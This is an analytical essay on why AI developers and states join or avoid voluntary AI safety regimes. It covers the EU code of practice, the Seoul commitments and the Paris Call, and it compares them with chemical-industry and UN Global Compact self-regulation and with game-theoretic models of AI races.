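Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU code in full, although its terms are the most demanding of the four texts. Only three of the five joined the accord, whose terms are much lighter. Demanding terms alone therefore don't explain why large companies stay out. This is compatible with Mengesha's argument, because the AI Act applies to every provider that sells in the EU. A company that refuses the code must still meet the main duties, as must its rivals. Signing is then mostly a choice about how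 to prove compliance.

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories a simpler way to comply with the AI Act. Enforcement would focus on whether they followed the code, which would make it more predictable. Providers that didn't sign could expect stricter controls, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Such an offer can bring in even a company that dislikes the law. The French developer Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay of the AI Act. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the code.

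### What keeps small developers out

A rule can burden small and large companies differently. Suppose a code requires tests that cost €2 million a year, and also delays each year's new model by a month, which costs a company one month's revenue.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | €24 million | €24 billion |
| Cost of tests | €2 million (8.3%) | €2 million (0.008%) |
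| Cost of delay | €2 million (8.3%) | €2 billion (8.3%) |
| Total share of revenue | 16.7% | 8.3% |

The tests cost the large developer a negligible share of its revenue but take a twelfth of the small one's. The delay costs both the same share. Paying for the small developer's tests would make their burdens equal, but it would not persuade the large one, which objects to the delay. The figures are invented, and testing a larger model usually costs more, which would narrow the gap.

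The EU code removes much of this fixed cost. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so other providers have only the transparency and copyright chapters to follow. The AI Office supplies a standard form for the transparency chapter. The AI Act also exempts developers from much of the documentation if they release a model under a free and open licence, unless the model poses the kind of large-scale risk that the safety chapter covers.

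Small companies have joined on these terms. At least nine of the 21 full signatories are European, among them Pleias and LINAGORA in France, Almawave in Italy and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Most have a tiny fraction of Google's resources. This suggests that small developers can afford to take part, at least when the duties are scaled to their size. It does not show that they join as often as large ones, because nobody has published a list of all the small providers that could have signed.

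About 190 organisations signed the labelling code, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That is about nine times as many as signed the code for general-purpose models, but the two counts don't measure relative popularity because the labelling code is also open to organisations that merely use generative AI. These far outnumber developers of general-purpose models.

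A lack of invitations better explains why small developers are absent from the other regimes. A start-up cannot join the Frontier Model Forum without a frontier model, and only companies at the White House lunch could sign the accord there, though Zuckerberg called it a start that the whole industry could join. The Paris Call is the most accessible of the recent texts, and five of its ten company signatories are not in the table above.

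Some of these promises, such as the Paris Call's commitment on shutdown mechanisms, are harder to keep for developers of open-weight models than for companies that run their models on their own servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once others have copied it, its developer can no longer shut it down or withdraw it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both release open-weight models, and Hugging Face's business is hosting them, yet all three signed. Either they think they can find a workable meaning for the commitment, or they expect nobody to enforce it strictly.

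### Chinese developers and the role of home governments

No large Chinese developer has signed the EU code or the Paris Call. However, Zhipu signed the company commitments at the Seoul summit, which is evidence that the Chinese government has no general ban on joining such agreements. The government itself did not join the summit's ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

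Chinese companies also make similar promises at home. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 through a national industry alliance, including a promise to test their models for dangerous behaviour. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, none of which are on the EU list. Since these companies signed at home, their absence in Europe probably has more to do with who is asking, or with what the EU wants them to disclose, than with a refusal to make safety promises. They may also have less to gain from the EU code if they sell few services there.

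Home governments can push companies towards a regime as well as away from one. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had to take its newest models offline in June 2026 to comply with an American government directive, which the company thought unjustified. After such an experience, a developer has a strong reason to sign an agreement the president presents, whatever it thinks of the text. But Microsoft and Amazon showed that companies have some room to decline even a direct request from the White House.

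The American government also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code, as Bertuzzi reported in 2025, but nearly all the leading American developers signed it. The government's position on the Paris Call was less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the government did not sign.

Most company signatories of the Paris Call came from countries that were not on the first day's list, so developers were not simply following their own governments. The exceptions were Mistral and Cohere. Britain and Japan, the home countries of Synthesia and Sakana AI, appeared a day later, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without the United States.

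Close financial ties to the Canadian government may have influenced Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the government had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company. A government that invests that much in a developer can expect it to appear beside the prime minister when he signs an international text. But Cohere had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the EU code in 2025, so it may not have needed persuading.

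### Which companies keep their promises

Signing a commitment is easy when nobody checks whether it is kept. In late 2023, four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release. By April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. All the companies could afford to provide it. The delay may have come from disputes over security and the form of access, which the new institute and its first partners still had to settle.

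The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they involved publishing a document. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. They included Naver, G42 and the small American start-up Magic, but not the far richer Samsung. Wealth evidently did not decide which companies wrote a policy. Publishing a policy also does not prove that a company follows it, because outsiders usually cannot observe the decisions it is supposed to govern.

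The most detailed scoring covers eight earlier voluntary commitments, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. They included commitments on outside testing, watermarking and protecting models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into specific questions and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly.

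OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A low score here is ambiguous, because a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues treat nondisclosure as a failing in itself, since a promise nobody can verify provides no accountability.

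The scores do not rise steadily with size. OpenAI was much smaller than Amazon, Apple, Google or Microsoft, yet it outscored them all. The seven companies that signed first scored higher on average than those that joined later. Several of the first seven built frontier models, the main subject of the commitments, whereas later signatories such as Salesforce and Palantir mostly built products on top of models. The first group could therefore have scored higher because they had more experience and the commitments were more relevant to their work, as well as because they were more enthusiastic. Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring in 2026, either for these commitments or for the newer ones.

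### Lessons from chemicals and the UN Global Compact

Voluntary programmes in other industries have run long enough to show what happens after companies join. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution. The industry's main trade association required all its members to take part, so companies could stay out only by not belonging to the association.

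In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong, and so were those that polluted more. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme had no effective penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from its reputation without reducing pollution.

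A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme in either study, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. For example, a company that expected trouble with its emissions might have had more reason to seek the label.

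Large chemical companies joined Responsible Care, contrary to the expectation that powerful companies stay away from shared regimes. They had the most to lose from public distrust, and membership was a small burden for them. In AI, too, the best-known companies have signed most of the voluntary texts. But the chemical evidence suggests that these signatures shouldn't be treated as proof of safety, because a weak regime may especially attract companies with something to hide.

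*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) examined this risk by comparing four American trade association programmes. Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting companies, whereas a forestry programme that could expel members tended to attract cleaner ones. This suggests that penalties affect who joins as well as how members behave, although with only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain the contrast. Mengesha proposes using penalties in AI too. Developers would file plans for responding to particular emergencies and lose a deposit if they failed to act on them. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Computing power would appeal most to small developers, and government contracts to large ones.

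The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that size made joining more likely. The sample left out small companies, for which cost might matter more.

Size also affects who stays. The Compact requires members to report regularly on their progress and removes those that don't. In *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, Knudsen (2011) found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to be removed than large ones. Small companies evidently found it easier to sign than to find someone to write the report every year. The EU's standard form may make reporting easier for small AI developers.

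In *Bluewashing the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2015) followed American companies over a decade and found that Compact members did worse than non-members on the most costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and the environment. Members improved only in more superficial ways. Large companies may therefore remain members because they can afford to report, while doing little of the expensive work the reports are supposed to describe.

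## Do developers and states respond in the same way?

Keohane and Ostrom (1994), in *Local Commons and Global Interdependence*, asked how far findings about villagers who share a resource apply to states. Robert Keohane is a political scientist who has studied cooperation between governments. Their book starts from the observation that states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, and villagers may effectively have none either if the nearest officials are far away. Both have still built lasting arrangements on their own norms, rules and procedures.

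AI developers are a third kind of party, always subject to at least one government and often to several. OpenAI, for instance, has to obey American law at home and European law when it sells in Europe.

### What carries over from villages

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives three reasons why research on small groups is relevant to international cooperation. First, many local and global problems are similar in substance. Second, the parties face the same basic choice at both levels, since restraint benefits everyone but burdens the party that practises it. Third, a global regime that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. *Design principles for global commons* extends Ostrom's principles from natural resources to emerging technologies.

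*Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, describes why shared resources are harder to manage at a global scale. More parties have to agree, and they have less in common. Resources affect one another in complicated ways, and rapid change makes past experience less useful. Villagers who ruined a pasture could sometimes move to another, but people who ruin a global resource have nowhere else to go.

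These difficulties do not all apply equally to AI. The number of parties is less of an obstacle, because only two states and a few companies lead in frontier AI, whereas the atmosphere has billions of users. Rapid change is probably a greater obstacle. A village can adjust its water rules over many seasons, but a test for an AI model may be out of date within a year.

The rule for making decisions also differs. A village assembly can often outvote a reluctant farmer, but states join treaties only by their own consent. Ostrom and colleagues note that this allows some governments to hold out for special privileges. India and China did this before they joined the Montreal Protocol. Companies are more like the farmer, because a legislature can pass a law they all oppose.

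### Five factors compared

The table compares developers and states on five factors that could affect whether they join. Evidence is "strong" where the text of a law settles the point, "moderate" where several observed decisions support it, and "weak" where the point rests mostly on inference.

| | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone compel them? | Yes, where they operate or sell (strong) | Rarely without their consent (strong) |
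| What does staying out cost? | Closer supervision in the EU, but little elsewhere (moderate) | Little, unless members control something the state needs (moderate for environmental treaties, weak for AI) |
| Whom do they answer to? | Investors, customers and staff (weak as an explanation of who joins) | Voters or a ruling party (moderate for the United States, weak for China) |
| What does wealth change? | It makes compliance cheaper (moderate) and may make refusal easier (weak) | It helps states carry out agreements (moderate) and may let leading powers do without them (weak) |
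| Can they shape the terms? | Sometimes, by drafting or lobbying (moderate) | Yes, because a treaty needs their consent (strong), though weak states often have little influence (moderate) |

The two kinds of party differ most clearly on compulsion. They differ less on wealth, which can have opposite effects on both.

### Who can compel a developer or a state

The AI Act still applies to a developer that declines to sign the EU code of practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

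A developer could escape European rules by leaving the European market. That would be a serious loss for Google or Microsoft but a small one for a Chinese company with few European customers. Europe's power to compel a company therefore depends on how much the company needs the European market.

Some American states have added their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, even if they never signed the Seoul commitments. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that invests more than $100 billion a year, so public embarrassment may be the stronger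 pressure.

States are in a different legal position because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Some treaty rules can still bind such a state by becoming customary law, and the UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto those orders, so the Council cannot order either of them to limit AI.

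A regulator can change the prisoner's dilemma by fining careless parties. In the earlier figures, a party that shows restraint gets 6 if its rival does too and 1 if it does not, while a careless party gets 8 or 3. A fine of 3 would reduce the careless party's payoffs to 5 and 0, making restraint better whatever the rival does. Two developers that sell in the same market can escape the dilemma this way without trusting each other, but two great powers cannot, because nobody can fine both of them.

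Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that the threat of a law may lead companies to restrain themselves, so that campaigning for the law is no longer worth the trouble. For example, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide 7 of the 10, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers then will not campaign, and the companies avoid the strictest part of the law.

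Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups. Those members may also have influenced companies in other ways, for instance as customers, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect. But *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also describes industries that promised to reduce their environmental impact partly to avoid costly regulation.

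States can also use their authority over companies to make an international agreement work. Mitchell (1994), in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, studied international rules against deliberate oil discharges by tankers at sea. Tanker operators gained little from a cleaner ocean and had few reasons to limit their discharges. Mitchell found that the rules succeeded by preventing most violations and deterring the rest. One rule required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which left crews with much less oily water to dump.

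States chose to join that regime, and the companies then had to obey it. An AI treaty could work the same way, with governments agreeing to rules and then imposing them on developers. Developers' support or opposition would matter mainly through their influence on the governments negotiating the treaty.

Even a strong government can compel only so much. Ostrom and colleagues warn that if outsiders impose rules without consulting a resource's users, the users may play "cops and robbers" with the authorities. An AI developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does, so it has plenty of opportunity to evade the rules in the same way.

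### Investors, customers and voters

Private companies usually have three reasons to make their products safe: customers may go elsewhere, courts may hold them liable, and regulators may step in. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that all three appear weaker for AI than for most other products. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot easily reward a careful developer. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product.

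A developer that delays a model for testing may lose the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage is uncertain, because a later entrant can learn from the first company's research and may face clearer regulation. They therefore present their argument as a pessimistic scenario. They also doubt that only profit matters, since technology company employees have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build.

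Governments answer to voters or to a ruling party, who may care about jobs, national security and prestige as well as safety. When American voters chose a new president, their country's position on AI texts changed within weeks. The evidence includes no case of a developer changing its position that quickly because its investors or customers demanded it. Such pressure may exist, but it is harder to observe than an election.

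Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate:

- they trust one another;
- they gain a great deal if they all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates alone does not lose much;
- a company that exploits the others' cooperation does not gain much;
- they all lose heavily if none of them cooperates.

The conditions in this list apply to states as well as companies, but they are harder for states to change. A common law can reduce what a company gains by exploiting the others, whereas states would have to agree on the penalty themselves. The third condition is also harder for states to meet, because a state that cooperates alone may fear for its security, while a company may lose customers.

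### What wealth and influence change

Wealth makes joining easier to afford for both companies and governments, since it pays for a company's compliance staff and a government's testing institute. But rich companies may also want regulation for commercial reasons. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that when the largest companies call for rules, they are partly hoping to strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. Han (2022) likewise notes, in an overview of AI race research in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter a market.

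Leading states have less to gain in this way. A rule with high fixed costs may keep a start-up out of a market, but it is unlikely to stop China from developing AI. A great power that wants to hold back a rival can use export controls, which don't require a shared safety regime.

A state has formal influence over a treaty because it has the right to refuse to join, but threatening to refuse achieves little if its absence would not matter to the other states. Companies seldom have even this formal right. Just Security points out that international organisations are poorly suited to direct participation by private companies and often strongly oppose it. Some companies have instead acted through governments.

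### Governments and developers depend on each other

The decisions of states and developers are linked, because governments rely on companies for models, expertise and economic growth. Just Security reports that in 2014 academic institutions released most machine learning models, whereas by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant new ones. In 2021 the American government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory. Around 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. These figures predate the much larger investments of 2025 and 2026.

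This dependence makes governments cautious about strict regulation, which most fear would drive innovation abroad. Just Security considers this fear rational for small countries. A country's refusal to join a regime may therefore reflect its companies' interests, as French and German lobbying over the AI Act did.

Developers depend on governments in return, because they need permits, power supplies and often public contracts. A government that is determined enough can also do great harm to even a wealthy company. Just Security describes China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, which wiped trillions of dollars off their share value, but doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs.

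A developer may therefore sign a text because its government wants it to, or stay away because its government objects, which makes signatures harder to interpret. When five American developers sign an accord at the White House, they are responding to the same president, so their signatures are weaker evidence than five separate decisions would be. If the United States and Meta both reject a text, either may have influenced the other, or both may simply dislike the terms. Cases in which a company and its home government disagree are more informative. For example, three American developers signed the Paris Call without the United States.

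### Models of AI races

Mathematical models can show how inequality might affect safety when nobody can enforce a rule. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated a race in which each competitor either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions take money and time, so a competitor that skips them works faster, but a disaster may destroy everything it has gained. The first to finish wins a large prize, and two that finish together share it. Strategies that earn more then spread through the population.

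Suppose the prize is worth 100, careless competitors work 1.5 times as fast, and carelessness leads to disaster half the time. The model counts a prize won in two-thirds of the time as worth 1.5 times as much. Leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way, the average results are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful competitor gets | 50 | 0 |
| A careless competitor gets | 75 | 37.5 |

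Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 50 they get when both are careful to the 37.5 they get when both are careless. With this speed advantage, the model predicts that carelessness will spread whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, against the competitors' common interest. For a speed advantage of s, the limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Above the upper limit, the risk is high enough for caution to spread without regulation.

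Cimpeanu and colleagues then changed who competes with whom. When every competitor had the same number of rivals, the result was almost the same as when everyone competed with everyone. When a small number of competitors had very many rivals and most had only a few, carelessness became less common under almost all the conditions they tried. They conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by targeting a small, well-connected minority.

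This supports the view that inequality can help, but only inequality in how many rivals each competitor has. In the model, competitors that make the same choice work equally fast, and all gain equally from winning. The model does not cover what happens when one has more money or computing power.

A lead in speed could also make caution easier. If the leader is naturally twice as fast as its rival, and carelessness multiplies a competitor's speed by only 1.5, the rival cannot win by being careless and the leader can take precautions without falling behind. Askell and colleagues cite research on races without a finishing line, which also suggests that a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. If the lead is narrow, however, carelessness may be enough for the rival to overtake.

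The race model needs further changes before it can be applied to states. A careful company that loses the race gets nothing, but a careful state that loses may also lose its security. In the model, a disaster harms only the careless competitors, whereas a real one could kill people in a country that had taken every precaution. The next table adds these two losses to the simple example. It shows the risk of disaster above which caution is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless.

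| Losses added to the model | Caution pays above a risk of |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| A careful state loses 100 if a careless rival wins | 85% |
| A disaster costs both states 100 | 54% |
| Both | 65% |

Caution is harder when competitors fear being overtaken and easier when they fear a shared disaster. Replacing companies with states could therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on which loss the states' leaders fear more. The figures are invented, but the two fears would have opposite effects for any losses of this kind.

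In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) believe that both fears are justified. They argue that a race between the United States and China could end with one overtaking the other, a war, or humans losing control of AI. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about which is ahead. But they do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be giving up precautions to win a race that China has not fully joined.

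The finding about well-connected competitors is also hard to apply to states. It comes from simulations with at least 100 competitors, in which successful strategies spread. There are only two leading AI powers, and neither has dozens of similar states to learn from.

Penalties work better in these models when they are tied to a promise. Han reports that punishing every careless competitor also suppressed beneficial risk-taking. Punishing only those that broke a voluntary commitment to caution avoided most of this problem and still greatly reduced harmful carelessness. A treaty similarly binds only those that accept it, but somebody still has to apply the penalty.

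Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare forms of governance without simulating a race. They conclude that governance below the national level is not enough when the individual rewards of a harmful act outweigh the social disapproval it brings. They give the example of a small American drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. A regime that included only the richest developers would not have covered that company.

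### Which account the evidence favours

The argument that developers and states respond alike is that both have been selective about which arrangements they join. The United States and Meta have each joined an arrangement they helped write, and each has accepted a text written by others that required little change from them.

Research on environmental rules supports this account. Oye and Maxwell (1994) found in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that regulation works best when it benefits those who have to follow it. If the costs fall on a few parties and the benefits are spread widely, the few tend to organise against the rules, although compensation can change their minds. A limit on training frontier models would concentrate costs on the leading developers and the leading states, so both would probably resist it.

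The argument that developers and states respond differently is that the law can bind developers whether or not they agree to it. Five of the seven American developers compared earlier signed the demanding EU code in full, knowing that the AI Act would apply to them anyway. Neither leading power has accepted binding limits on its own frontier AI, and no authority could impose such limits on either.

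But legal pressure does not explain every signature. All seven of those developers agreed to the Seoul commitments when no law backed them. Companies, like states, will evidently sign undemanding texts without being forced to. The law probably matters more when the terms would require a company to change what it does.

The Paris Call allows the most direct comparison because both states and companies can sign it. By 10 November 2026, three of the seven American developers had signed, and neither the United States nor China had. These numbers are too small to show a difference between developers and states. If each of the two states had been as likely to sign as the average developer in that group, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that neither signed.

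On balance, the evidence suggests that developers and states differ more in the pressures they face than in how they decide. Both appear to compare a regime's terms with what they can get outside it, but governments can penalise a developer for refusing to join far more easily than anyone can penalise a great power. The legal part of this conclusion is firm, but the part about behaviour is tentative because it relies on a small number of decisions, many of which influenced one another, and on reasons that the parties seldom stated in full.
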